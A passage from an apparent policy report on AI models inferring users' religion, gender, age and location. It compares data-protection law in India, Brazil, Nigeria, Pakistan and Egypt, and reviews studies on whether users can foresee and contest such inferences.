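| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT reveals about as much as the older sources, though different sources are better for different traits. The broad conclusion is sound, but some of the rankings of the sources rest on very few people. Only 38 of the 212 people were women, and the model correctly classified about 20 of them from ChatGPT, 23 from Google searches, 22 from YouTube searches and 18 from viewing. Always answering "male" would have scored 0.74 on gender, so the scores near 0.9 are less impressive than they look.

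The same caution applies to religion, for which the study gives no baseline. If the group were 80% Hindu, like India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as the model scored using ChatGPT data. The model did better with YouTube searches because people look up prayers and scripture there. It also relied on indirect signs, such as whether someone preferred Pakistani or Indian dramas and whether they typed in Urdu or Hindi script. A Hindu who enjoys Pakistani dramas could therefore be given a false label that reduces replies from employers, as the experiment with job applications found.

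Income was hard to guess because well-off people search for ordinary things and students look up luxuries they cannot afford. The model tended to place richer users in a middle bracket.

The model did not place any of the 18 participants aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket, whichever of the four sources it used. This casts some doubt on the explanation that it mistakes older users for young ones because they discuss modern software with ChatGPT. It may instead rarely predict the oldest bracket, whatever the input.

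The participants also stated their caste, but the researchers chose not to have the model predict it because doing so might legitimize caste profiling. That choice is defensible, but it means the study doesn't show how well software can infer caste, the trait whose exposure may harm some Indians the most.

### Redaction tools in Malaysia

A group can also be more exposed because the tools meant to protect it work badly for it. Most tests of redaction use American names, addresses and identity numbers. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted one such test to Malaysia in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. They created 100 fictional people from patterns in Malaysian census data and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meetings about them, in Malaysian English and in Malay. The texts included local details such as the national identity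 number, which encodes its holder's date of birth, state and gender.

Eight tools then redacted the texts, and Claude tried to identify the person each text described. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if Claude recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if the remaining details gave it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. They used a standard score to measure how much of the original wording survived, where 1 means no change. The table gives averages for five of the eight tools on texts that state personal details openly.

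| Tool | English: re-identified | English: wording kept | Malay: re-identified | Malay: wording kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |
| GliNER | 62% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, first prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, second prompt | 26% | 0.83 | 23% | 0.77 |

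The re-identification rate was higher in Malay than in English for four of the eight tools and lower for the other four, and most of the differences were small. But Presidio achieved its slightly lower rate by making the text unreadable, and OpenAI's filter kept the text readable but left far more people identifiable. A Malaysian hospital could easily buy a tool based on its English results and get one of these two outcomes.

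Even in English, OpenAI's filter performed worse when details took an unusual form, with re-identification rising from 18% for standard forms to 59% for unusual ones. Anthropic's general-purpose language model performed best in both languages, but Anthropic's models also wrote the texts and tried to identify the people in them, which may have skewed the results in its favour.

Chew and colleagues found that language models outperformed the other tools, as in the original American test, but by a wider margin. Their clearest comparison, between two languages within Malaysia, supports the idea that protection varies with language, but it does not show that Malaysians as a whole are worse protected than Americans.

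### Where a photograph was taken

Researchers have measured regional differences more often with photographs than with text. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on street scenes from the ten largest cities in each of six countries. On average, the models named the right country for 85% of American scenes, 79% of Indian, 70% of Brazilian, 65% of Australian, 59% of Russian and 57% of Nigerian ones. India, Brazil and Nigeria rank in the same order as in the ChatGPT study, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one set of users. But the models recognised India and Brazil more often than Australia, so the divide is not simply between rich and poor countries.

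GPT-4o guessed Lagos too often when locating Nigerian scenes. It had three attempts at each of 100 scenes, ten of them from Lagos, and answered "Lagos" in 131 of the 300 attempts, although only 30 attempts were at Lagos scenes. It never named Uyo or Nnewi. It found the right city for 22% of Nigerian scenes and 57% of American ones. These errors help protect a woman in Uyo who is hiding from a violent former partner, but an aid agency that used the model to locate photographs of a flood could send help to the wrong city.

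Huang and colleagues also compared 60 of the world's largest cities. The models named the right city for 49% of scenes from cities with many millionaires and 42% of scenes from the other cities. A likely cause is an uneven supply of training photographs. *Flickr Africa* (2023) reports that Flickr had 18 times as many location-tagged images of Switzerland as of Sierra Leone, which has a similar population, and that foreigners took most of the African images.

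*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap. Models scored 42.7% higher on images from YouTube videos, mostly about Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. The puzzles from the two sites may also differ in difficulty. The figure does not measure performance in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, though later work cites it as a gap between the best and worst regions of the world.

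None of these tests shows why a model errs. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) came closer by changing one thing at a time. The researchers edited 329 photographs from seven parts of the world to add a person to each, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothes. The place stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the scenery should have given the same answer.

Adding a person to a photograph often changed where programs guessed it was taken. GeoCLIP, a program built to locate photographs, was right to within 2,500 kilometres for 82% of the original images and 55% of the edited ones. To account for the scenery the person hid, the researchers blacked out the person's outline in both versions. Accuracy was then about 73% for each, so the hidden scenery explains only about a third of the drop. Most of the rest came from the person. Among guesses that had been outside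 the region associated with the added person's race, more than 28% moved into it with three specialised programs, and between 16% and 24% did with four general-purpose models.

Blurring faces, a common privacy measure, removed less than half of the person's effect because clothes, skin and posture remained visible. For some groups, adding a person who matched the region made the models more accurate. Zaman and Garimella describe the same split, in which people who fit a stereotype are easier to locate and those who don't are misplaced.

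The stereotypes can cause errors in opposite directions, though, so "bias towards the West" doesn't describe all of them. A model's guess may shift towards Africa when a photograph taken in Florence shows a Black tourist, and towards the United States when a programmer in Lagos writes in fluent English.

Results for sound recordings are also mixed. In *The Sonar Moment* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified where recordings were made more reliably for Africa, Asia and Europe than for South America and Oceania. Another model, Qwen3-Omni, assigned many recordings from other continents to North America.

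### Languages and dialects

Nigerians may be harder to recognise partly because models have less information about Nigeria. *NaijaFacts* (2026) reports that, in English, models correctly answered about half of the questions about the United States and Britain but scored 30 points lower on Nigeria. The gap appeared in all five languages tested, though it shrank to 16 points in Yoruba, mainly because the models also did much worse on the other two countries. A model that does not recognise the name of a Nigerian bank or exam cannot use it as a clue, so users in Nigeria would be harder to expose and easier to place in the wrong country. That link is plausible, but the test measured factual knowledge, not guesses about people.

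A model can recognise where a dialect comes from even if it understands the dialect poorly. *Far Out* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models understood Indian and Nigerian English less well than standard American or British English, yet Llama identified 95% of the Indians in the ChatGPT study. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026) reviewed 203 papers in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* and warn that traces of a writer's dialect or first language remain after names are removed and can reveal region or ethnicity. A Nigerian who writes to ChatGPT in distinctly Nigerian English may therefore be exposed, while one who writes like an American may be misread.

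Language may also affect guesses about gender. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that the characters in model-written media content skewed more male in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili than in English with a country label. Hausa showed no clear shift. If the same skew applies to guesses about users, models would misread a woman who writes in Hindi as a man more often than a woman who writes in English. Testing this would require messages from the same women in both languages, which none of these studies had.

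## What the law gives users in India, Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Egypt

The Nigerians and Pakistanis whom the language model misread in Zaman and Garimella's study would have to seek a remedy mostly under their own countries' laws. Brazil and Nigeria have laws similar to the GDPR, and authorities in both countries have acted against Meta. Egypt has strict rules, but its regulator has hardly begun to apply them. India's main rules take effect in May 2027, and Pakistan has no general data-protection law.

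Suppose a woman asks an American company's chatbot for prayer times and recipes to break the Ramadan fast. The company infers that she is Muslim, adds this to her advertising profile and shows her advertisements for pilgrimages. She never stated her religion, and the inference may be wrong, since she could be cooking for a neighbour. She wants to see what the company has inferred, have it corrected or deleted, and stop the advertisements.

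If she lives in Berlin, the company needs her explicit consent or another Article 9 exception. She can ask for a copy of her data, which the company must normally supply within a month, or three if the request is complex. She can also object to direct marketing at any time. If the company ignores her, she can complain to a German regulator or sue.

The table compares the other five countries as of December 2026.

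| | Does "personal data" include inferences? | Special category that includes religion? | Rights over profiling or automated decisions? | In force? | Action against a large foreign platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Very likely, but the 2023 Act does not mention them | No | No, apart from limits on tracking children | Main duties from May 2027 | Competition authority fined Meta |
| Brazil | Yes, with express wording on behavioural profiles | Yes | Review of fully automated decisions | Yes | Data regulator suspended Meta's AI training |
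| Nigeria | Very likely | Yes | Limits on fully automated decisions, and objection to marketing profiles | Yes | Data and consumer regulators penalised Meta |
| Pakistan | No general law | No general law | No general law | No | None under a data-protection law |
| Egypt | Very likely | Yes | General right to object to processing "or its results" | Yes, and the compliance period ended on 1 November 2026 | None announced |

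### India before and after May 2027

India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* defines personal data as any data about a person who is identifiable from it or in connection with it, and defines data to include opinions as well as facts. A company's opinion that a user is Muslim seems to fit both definitions.

A company could still argue that the Act does not cover inferences made within India, because there it applies where personal data "is collected" in digital form, and software produces an inference instead of collecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) likewise treats collected and inferred information as separate, each raising different questions about accuracy and legal basis. But the argument would not help a company that draws its inferences in America, because the clause on processing abroad omits the word "collected"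 and requires only that the processing be connected with offering goods or services to people in India.

The Act has no special category for sensitive data, so a user's religion is covered by the same rules as any other personal data. This matters less than it would in Europe, because the Act does not let a company rely on its own legitimate interests to justify using data. For advertising, the company will usually need consent even to use an inferred age or income. The Act does let a company use data for the purpose for which someone volunteered it, such as a phone number that a customer gives a pharmacy to get a receipt. On that reasoning, the chatbot company may use the woman's question to find prayer times, but would need consent to build an advertising profile from it.

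Consent must be specific, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's illustrations, a patient agrees to let a telemedicine app read her contacts, but her consent is not valid for them because the app does not need them. But if the chatbot company names personalised advertising as a purpose, it can argue that the inference is necessary for that purpose. The woman's protection would then depend on a notice that she may not read.

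The gap is wider for anything she has posted publicly, because the Act does not apply to personal data that people make public themselves. The Act gives the example of someone who blogs her views on social media. A company could collect and analyse those posts without her consent. She could argue that the Act still covers what the company inferred, because she never published it, but no court has decided the point. The GDPR still applies to public posts, although Article 9 is less strict about them.

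From May 2027 the woman will be able to ask for a summary of her data and the names of the organisations that received it. She will also be able to have data corrected or erased, and to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. The company may take up to 90 days to answer a grievance, after which she can go to the Data Protection Board. The company must ensure that her data is accurate if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects her or pass it to another company. That duty could help someone about whom software has inferred something false, although it is unclear whether choosing an advertisement counts as such a decision. The Act gives adults no right to contest automated decisions. It bans behavioural monitoring of under-18s and advertising targeted at them.

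Until then she has only rules from 2011, which let people review information they have provided but not information a company has inferred. The rules' list of sensitive data includes health and sexual orientation but not religion.

An earlier bill would have protected her much more clearly. People's Archive of Rural India's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019) quotes the bill's definition of personal data, which included "any inference drawn from such data for the purpose of profiling". An article on the legal site Mondaq gave inferred gender, age, sexual orientation and income as examples. A comparison by the industry body DSCI shows that the bill's sensitive categories included religious belief, as well as caste or tribe, which Article 9 does not name.

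The government withdrew the 2019 bill in 2022. The definition in the 2023 Act is broad enough to cover inferences without mentioning them, but a company might now argue that Parliament left them out deliberately. The argument is weak, though users would not have faced it under the old bill. The 2019 bill also covered foreign companies that profiled people in India. The 2023 Act covers foreign processing only if it is connected with offering goods or services there, so a data broker abroad that profiles people in India without offering them anything may escape it.

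### Brazil's rules on profiles

Brazil's general data-protection law, the LGPD, has applied since September 2020. It lists religion as sensitive data and extends its rules for sensitive data to any processing that reveals such data and may harm the person. The chatbot company would therefore need either the woman's specific and prominent consent or one of a few exceptions. The company's own legitimate interests are not among those exceptions.

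The harm condition makes the Brazilian rule narrower than the CJEU's reading of Article 9. The law requires only that the processing "may" cause harm, so a stored label that a relative or employer could see probably meets the test, even if the company argues that an advertisement for a pilgrimage harms nobody. The same condition sensibly excludes a bookshop that never examines its customers' politics, a result European courts have not yet reached.

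A separate provision of the LGPD lets authorities treat data as personal if a company uses it to build a behavioural profile of a particular person, "if identified". Legislators placed it in the article on anonymised data, so it stops companies from avoiding the law by calling the data behind a profile anonymous. The condition "if identified" limits the provision, because an advertiser that knows a woman only by a device number might say it has not identified her. However, the LGPD's general definition of personal data also covers data about people who are identifiable.

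The woman can get a simplified answer to an access request immediately, or a full statement within 15 days, half the normal European period. She can also ask for a review of any solely automated decision that affects her interests, including one that defines her consumer profile or aspects of her personality. This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires a legal or similarly significant effect. The company must explain its criteria on request. If it withholds them as trade secrets, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination.

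However, a human doesn't have to carry out the review, so a company can use a second program to check the first. The 2018 law originally required human review, but the government removed the requirement before it took effect. Congress voted to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change.

Brazilian courts have dealt with inferences made for advertising. In 2018 the operator of a São Paulo metro line, ViaQuatro, installed screens whose cameras estimated the sex, age and emotions of passengers looking at them. The consumer group Idec sued, so no passenger had to discover the inference and complain alone. In 2021 a court ordered ViaQuatro to pay R$100,000, and in 2023 an appeal court raised the amount to R$500,000. The case is some evidence that the collective actions described earlier can work outside Europe, at least when the cameras are in plain view.

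### Nigeria and Meta

The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 follows the GDPR more closely. Its list of sensitive data covers personal data "relating to" religious beliefs, which seems to include inferences about someone's religion. The woman in Lagos can obtain her data "without constraint or unreasonable delay", have mistakes corrected, and object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. She can also refuse fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, although an advertisement would rarely have such effects.

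In March 2025, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission issued a directive that took effect that September and replaced a 2019 regulation. It includes a standard notice that people can send to an organisation to demand a remedy. The notice helps people without a lawyer, provided they know that the organisation has made an inference about them.

Two Nigerian authorities have penalised Meta. In July 2024 one of them, the consumer and competition regulator, imposed a $220 million penalty over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. It found, among other things, that Meta treated Nigerians worse than users in places with comparable laws. A tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025.

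The data-protection commission's own case is closer to the chatbot example. In February 2025 it ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, partly for using Nigerians' data for behavioural advertising without their express consent. Meta went to court, and the two sides settled that October. The settlement shows that the regulator can bring a global company to negotiate, but it ended the case without a contested judgment, so there was no ruling on whether a religion inferred from behaviour is sensitive data.

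Meta had also told a Nigerian court that the authorities' demands might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Meta could hardly make the same threat to the EU, where it would lose far more revenue by leaving, so Nigeria's regulators have less bargaining power than Europe's even though the laws are similar.

### Egypt's licences

Egypt's *Law No. 151 of 2020 Promulgating the Personal Data Protection Law* (2020) defines sensitive data as data that "discloses" religious beliefs, political views, health, finances or certain other facts, and it treats all data about children as sensitive. A controller needs a licence to handle sensitive data and, unless another law authorises the processing, the person's explicit written consent. As written, this is stricter than the GDPR, because an unlicensed company may not process data about a person's religion even if that person consents.

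It is unclear whether data "discloses" a person's religion under Egyptian law if it only allows someone to infer it. Hashish (2025), in *Smart Inference-Driven Risks*, concludes that the law leaves such inferences unprotected, because it does not mention them and no court has ruled on them. That may be too pessimistic. "Discloses" is close to the GDPR's "revealing", which the CJEU has applied to names and website visits from which sensitive information can only be deduced. Hashish also observes that the Egyptian list covers data because of what it will reveal, even if the data is not sensitive by nature, which supports the broader reading. An Egyptian court could adopt the CJEU's reasoning without any change to the law, but it doesn't have to.

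Hashish also criticizes the definitions for treating data that determines someone's economic identity as ordinary but data that discloses their finances as sensitive, so a company may not know when it needs written consent. Hashish proposes judging sensitivity by the risk that disclosure creates. Information about a common cold would then be ordinary, and a judge's home address would be sensitive. The change could most help gay Egyptians, whom security officers have entrapped through dating apps, because the current list of sensitive data omits sexual orientation.

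Under the law, the company must answer the woman within six working days. If she complains, the Personal Data Protection Center has 30 working days to decide, and the company then has seven working days to comply. The whole process should take less than nine weeks, whereas the person who challenged SCHUFA waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. She may also object to the processing or its results if they conflict with her fundamental rights. That right could cover an inference, although Hashish notes that the law has no rule on profiling.

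The woman may have to pay, however. The Center can let companies charge up to 20,000 Egyptian pounds when people exercise most of their rights, which is more than two months' pay at the minimum wage. The Center could choose a much lower fee, but a fee near the maximum would deter almost everyone from asking about an inference that might not exist.

Nobody yet knows whether the Center can meet these deadlines. The government issued the regulations in November 2025, more than five years after the law, and gave companies until 1 November 2026 to comply. Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), an analysis by an Egyptian digital-rights group, found that the law gives the Center 90 days to decide on a licence, while the regulations give it 90 working days. For a company that completed its application on 1 July, the 90 days ended on 29 September and the 90 working days no earlier than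 4 November, after the compliance deadline. If the Center does not reply, the application counts as rejected.

Masaar objects that a company could therefore suffer because of the Center's delay, even if nobody had found fault with its safeguards. Users could also suffer if licensing takes up the time officials need for complaints. Speakers at a panel reported in Mondaq's *Egypt Personal Data Protection Law* stressed that organisations would have to show "substantive and good faith compliance" after the deadline. The Center has not announced any action against a large foreign platform.

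### Pakistan without a general law

Pakistan's cabinet approved a Personal Data Protection Bill in July 2023 that would treat religious belief as sensitive, but no version appears to have become law by December 2026. Until Parliament passes one, the woman in Karachi has no general right to see what the company has inferred about her, correct it or stop its use. She can write to the company, which may answer under its own privacy policy.

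Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 offers users little help with inferred attributes. It punishes unauthorised use of "identity information" and lets victims ask the authorities to block or destroy it. But the term refers to information that identifies someone and gives access to data or a computer system, such as login details, so it does not cover a guess about a user's religion. The constitution protects dignity and the privacy of the home, but a petition against the Pakistani state would not easily affect an advertising profile held in California.

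The risks are higher in Pakistan than in most of the other countries. The law there makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for members of the Ahmadi minority to call themselves Muslims. If a chatbot inferred from someone's questions that he was Ahmadi and the label became known, he could face prosecution or violence. A false label could be dangerous too. In the burden formula, e and m would both be very high and r close to zero.

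### Why the GDPR may not follow a service to Lagos

The GDPR applies mainly to companies that process data in the context of the activities of an office or subsidiary in the EU, and to companies without an EU establishment that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

The second rule depends on where the user is. Under this rule, an American company that offers its chatbot in Berlin and Lagos must follow the GDPR for its users in Berlin but not for those in Lagos. Nationality makes no difference, so a Nigerian student in Berlin has the same protection as her German neighbour.

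The first rule can protect people anywhere. If the company's Irish subsidiary ran the Nigerian service and decided how to use its data, the woman in Lagos could rely on the GDPR against that subsidiary. Companies can avoid this by changing which subsidiary is responsible. Until 2018, Facebook's Irish company was responsible for users outside the United States and Canada. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to its American company, and they lost their clearest claim to rights under European law. OpenAI likewise serves people in the European Economic Area through an Irish company and most others through an American one.

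The woman would therefore usually have to send her demand to the American company and rely on her own country's law. Nigeria's Act has the widest reach, since it covers foreign companies that process the data of anyone in Nigeria. The LGPD covers services offered to people in Brazil and data collected there, and Brazilian authorities can serve documents on a foreign company through its local office.

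Egypt's law, unusually, applies to a foreigner abroad only if the conduct is also punishable, in some legal form, where it occurred. If the chatbot company draws its inferences in Ireland without consent, the GDPR satisfies that condition. If it does so in an American state with no general privacy law, it may have broken no local rule and could argue that the Egyptian law does not apply. The Egyptian law also requires foreign controllers to appoint a local representative, which gives the woman someone to write to but does not settle whether the company broke the law.

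### Do companies export European rules?

Some scholars think that users outside Europe benefit from the GDPR. Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that cannot afford to leave the European market must obey EU rules there, and it will apply them everywhere if that costs less than running two systems. It may then support similar laws elsewhere so that its competitors face the same costs.

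There is good evidence that the GDPR sometimes benefits people outside Europe. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main individual rights to its consumers worldwide. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the GDPR took effect, and reported in 2022 that even sites outside its scope had reduced their connections to third-party technology providers. Those connections often carry data about visitors, so people far from Europe probably became a little harder to profile.

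Governments have also copied the GDPR's rules. Nigeria's Act and Brazil's LGPD use many of its concepts, and in January 2026 the EU and Brazil recognised each other's protection as adequate, which lets personal data move freely between them. But Brazil dropped the right to human review of automated decisions, and India left out special categories of personal data.

Evidence from advertising and AI suggests that companies often don't extend European protections to users elsewhere. Facebook moved users to different terms to avoid applying one standard to all of them. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts after Irish regulators intervened, but went ahead in Brazil until the Brazilian regulator stopped it in July. OpenAI allows personalised advertising elsewhere but, at least initially, not in the European Economic Area. Jens Frankenreiter examined the privacy policies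 of American online services and found in 2022 that European law had spread to American consumers much less than scholars had assumed.

Bradford's theory explains the difference. European rules spread when a company cannot easily vary its product by country, and advertising is easy to vary. The chatbot company knows roughly where its users are because it sells advertisers access to them by country. It can switch off personalised ads in Berlin and leave them on in Lagos at almost no cost, while switching them off in both cities would lose it revenue. The woman in Lagos may therefore get the privacy dashboard built for Europeans but not their right to refuse the inference.

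### The regulators' size and powers

Brazil's regulator acted quickly against Meta. On 2 July 2024 it suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' posts to train AI and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to refuse. The LGPD caps fines for ordinary violations at 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million (about $9 million), while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A suspension can therefore hurt a large company more than a fine. In September 2025 the government turned the regulator into a full agency and created 200 specialist jobs for it.

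India's new Data Protection Board has four seats, for a country of about 1.4 billion people. The Board will be able to impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees (roughly $28 million), but the money will go to the state. From May 2027, the Act will also end people's existing right to compensation from companies that handle sensitive data carelessly. Someone who loses work because of a false inference will then have little financial reason to bring a case.

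India's strongest action so far came from its competition commission, which fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees in November 2024 over the same WhatsApp policy that led to Nigeria's larger penalty. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but lifted a five-year ban on sharing WhatsApp users' data for advertising. Competition law can thus be used against a platform before a data-protection law takes effect. It helps only where the company dominates a market, so it would do little against a small chatbot firm that infers religion.

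Egypt's Center gets part of its income from the companies it regulates, through licence fees of up to 2 million Egyptian pounds each and at least a third of the fines imposed under the law. This money could pay for the inspectors it needs, but it also gives the Center a financial reason to concentrate on licences, which bring in money even if they don't improve protection for users.

### What the laws let governments do

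A government may be the most dangerous recipient of an inference, and all four of the laws in force or due to take effect exempt some government activities. Brazil's LGPD leaves public security, defence and criminal investigation to separate legislation. Nigeria's Act exempts national-security and law-enforcement bodies from many duties, but some basic principles still apply, and the exemption is subject to constitutional rights.

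India's exemptions go further. The central government can exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order, and it can exempt groups of companies, including start-ups, from duties such as giving people notice and access to their data. Public bodies also have broad permission to reuse data. In one of the Act's illustrations, a pregnant woman enrols for maternity benefits, and the government may then use her data to decide whether she qualifies for other benefits. She may receive money she didn't know she could claim, but she cannot restrict information about her pregnancy to the maternity programme.

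Pakistan has no general data protection law. In January 2025, its parliament passed the Digital Nation Act, which promotes digital identity and data sharing between government bodies. Officials may therefore be able to combine people's records before those people have a general right to see or correct them.

Egypt's law does not apply to personal data held by the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the intelligence service or the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption body. Banks are largely exempt too, so a borrower cannot use the law to challenge a bank's score. Security bodies can have the Center order a company to alter, delete, hide or hand over personal data. If the chatbot company had stored a label that a user was gay or belonged to a religious minority, such an order could cover that label.

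The same bodies help run the regulator. The Center's board has 11 members, and the defence ministry, the interior ministry, the intelligence service and the Administrative Control Authority each appoint one. Decisions need two-thirds of those present, or eight votes when everyone attends, so these four appointees can block any decision by voting together.

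## Whether people can foresee and contest inferences

Consent protects people only if they can foresee what software will infer from what they share, and rights of access and correction protect them only if they can find out about an inference and get it changed. If most people can do both, existing law mainly needs better enforcement. If they can't, Solove's case against consent is stronger, and so is the case for rules that don't depend on individual complaints, such as bans on certain uses or limits on how companies train models.

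### Guessing what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short online comments by invented people. Each comment gave away one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Participants read four comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each attribute. One writer mentioned turning 30 and getting more respect for driving people around, which suggested that the writer was a taxi driver.

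Participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" in 48% of cases. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible answers counted as correct. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% spotted the attribute in all four comments, while 14% missed all four, about what random answers would produce. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

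A second score gave half the credit for spotting the right attribute and half for ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, which the researchers describe as 45% above chance. That overstates their performance, because someone who answered "very unlikely" to everything would score 0.50 without reading the comments. The two scores together imply that participants ruled out about 68% of the attributes a comment did not reveal, so they called an attribute likely in at most 32% of cases when the model could not infer it, compared with 48% when it could. They could partly foresee what the model would infer, but not well enough to make consent a reliable safeguard.

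People might do better than the participants when judging their own messages, since they know which facts they want to hide. But they might also do worse, since the participants knew the study was about privacy and were looking for clues. Some of the participants' false alarms may have been reasonable, because newer models might infer attributes that the model used to label the comments could not.

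### Rewriting to block an inference

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the comment's meaning. Participants succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT on the same task. A tool designed to remove explicit personal details succeeded 24% of the time when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words, counting only the comments in which it found something to change.

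One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant instead wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and the model no longer inferred Munich.

The researchers sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

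| Strategy | Rewrites | Blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 27 (37%) |
| Deleting words | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 (58%) |

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, because it often left the clue in place. There were too few rewrites using the other four strategies to compare them reliably. All the success rates are higher than users should expect, because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. But some failures may have been lucky guesses by the model, which could guess a writer's sex correctly half the time without any clue.

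Outside an experiment, nobody tells a user which attribute her message reveals. If participants had rewritten only the comments in which they spotted the attribute, and had succeeded at the same rate, they would have protected about 13% of all the comments (0.48 × 0.28).

### Reactions to inferences from real chats

People may not object to every inference they fail to foresee. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Their software made inferences about each person's identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals from their exported chats. Participants chose six inferences to rate, and the software added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category, for a total of 215 ratings.

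Average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, and participants felt more interest than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were intrusive and surprising averaged 1.7 for comfort, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant did not dispute that she might be socially isolated, but had not realised her chats could reveal it.

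Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them (9%). They rated about 34 as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those (65%). Radway and colleagues found a similar pattern with Priva-See. Judged by discomfort alone, misattribution seems usually worse than exposure, and women in the ChatGPT study therefore seem to have borne more of the burden than men. But participants saw the inferences in private, so the ratings do not capture what could happen if an employer or the police saw them. One participant called an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity sensitive "in the current political climate".

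Many of the errors arose because the software treated everything in a chat as a fact about the user. It drew conclusions about the user from a pasted job description, and it mistook a single request for a habit. Participants wanted to correct such mistakes. They often accepted accurate inferences if they could restrict who used them, and some wanted inferences to expire when a task was finished.

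Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve later conversations (3.8), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them to target ads (2.6) or outside tools using them to act on the user's behalf (2.3). Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the answers don't show whether participants objected to the advertisers or to the advertising. ChatGPT's advertising falls between the first two cases, because OpenAI chooses the ads itself and gives advertisers only totals.

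The study had few participants, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and its software only approximates what a company might infer. Still, participants could usually say whether an inference was accurate, useful or intrusive once they saw it. That is a reason for companies to show people inferences before using them, instead of relying on the consent people gave when they signed up.

### When several people share an account

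Both studies were American. No published study appears to have tested whether people in Brazil, India, Nigeria, Pakistan or Egypt can predict what a language model will infer about them. The nearest evidence is about privacy in general. Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022) found that men and women in Pakistan differed significantly in how they understood privacy and in their access to knowledge about it. Wang and colleagues found no gender difference in scores in the United States, but this may not hold in Pakistan.

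There is better evidence that several people may use one account. Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it’s for those rich women*, studied women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh whose relatives often borrowed or checked their phones. The women locked the phone or particular apps, deleted messages, used private modes or avoided some services. These methods can hide a message from a brother who picks up the phone, but mostly do not stop a company from analysing it. Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, proposed that phones in Bangladesh have separate accounts for shared and private use, which would also help software tell users apart.

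According to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, 77% of people who use shared devices in India are women. If a woman uses her husband's account, software may assign his interests to her or hers to him. An American participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had the same problem with a shared account.

Sharing an account also makes the right of access risky. A relative who knows the password can download the account's data, including any list of inferred interests. If the list suggests that a woman is pregnant, a right meant to protect her privacy could reveal the pregnancy to her family.

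### Asking for the inference

Getting a remedy takes several steps, and people drop out at each one. Suppose half the people affected by an inference suspect it exists, half of those ask to see it, half of those receive it, and half of those get it changed. About 6% would then have a remedy, so *r* in the burden formula would be about 0.06. Access matters most because the other rights depend on it, as Open Rights Group's *ICO consultation on Right of Access Guidance* points out.

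Bowyer (2022) and colleagues tested access by helping ten people in Britain send 41 requests to companies such as Google, Tesco and Spotify. Participants then judged each type of data. These are the shares of judgements that were positive:

| | Data they had supplied | Inferred data and profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Would be valuable to see | 57% | 82% |
| Company returned it | 53% | 39% |
| Complete | 55% | 11% |
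| Accurate | 92% | 25% |

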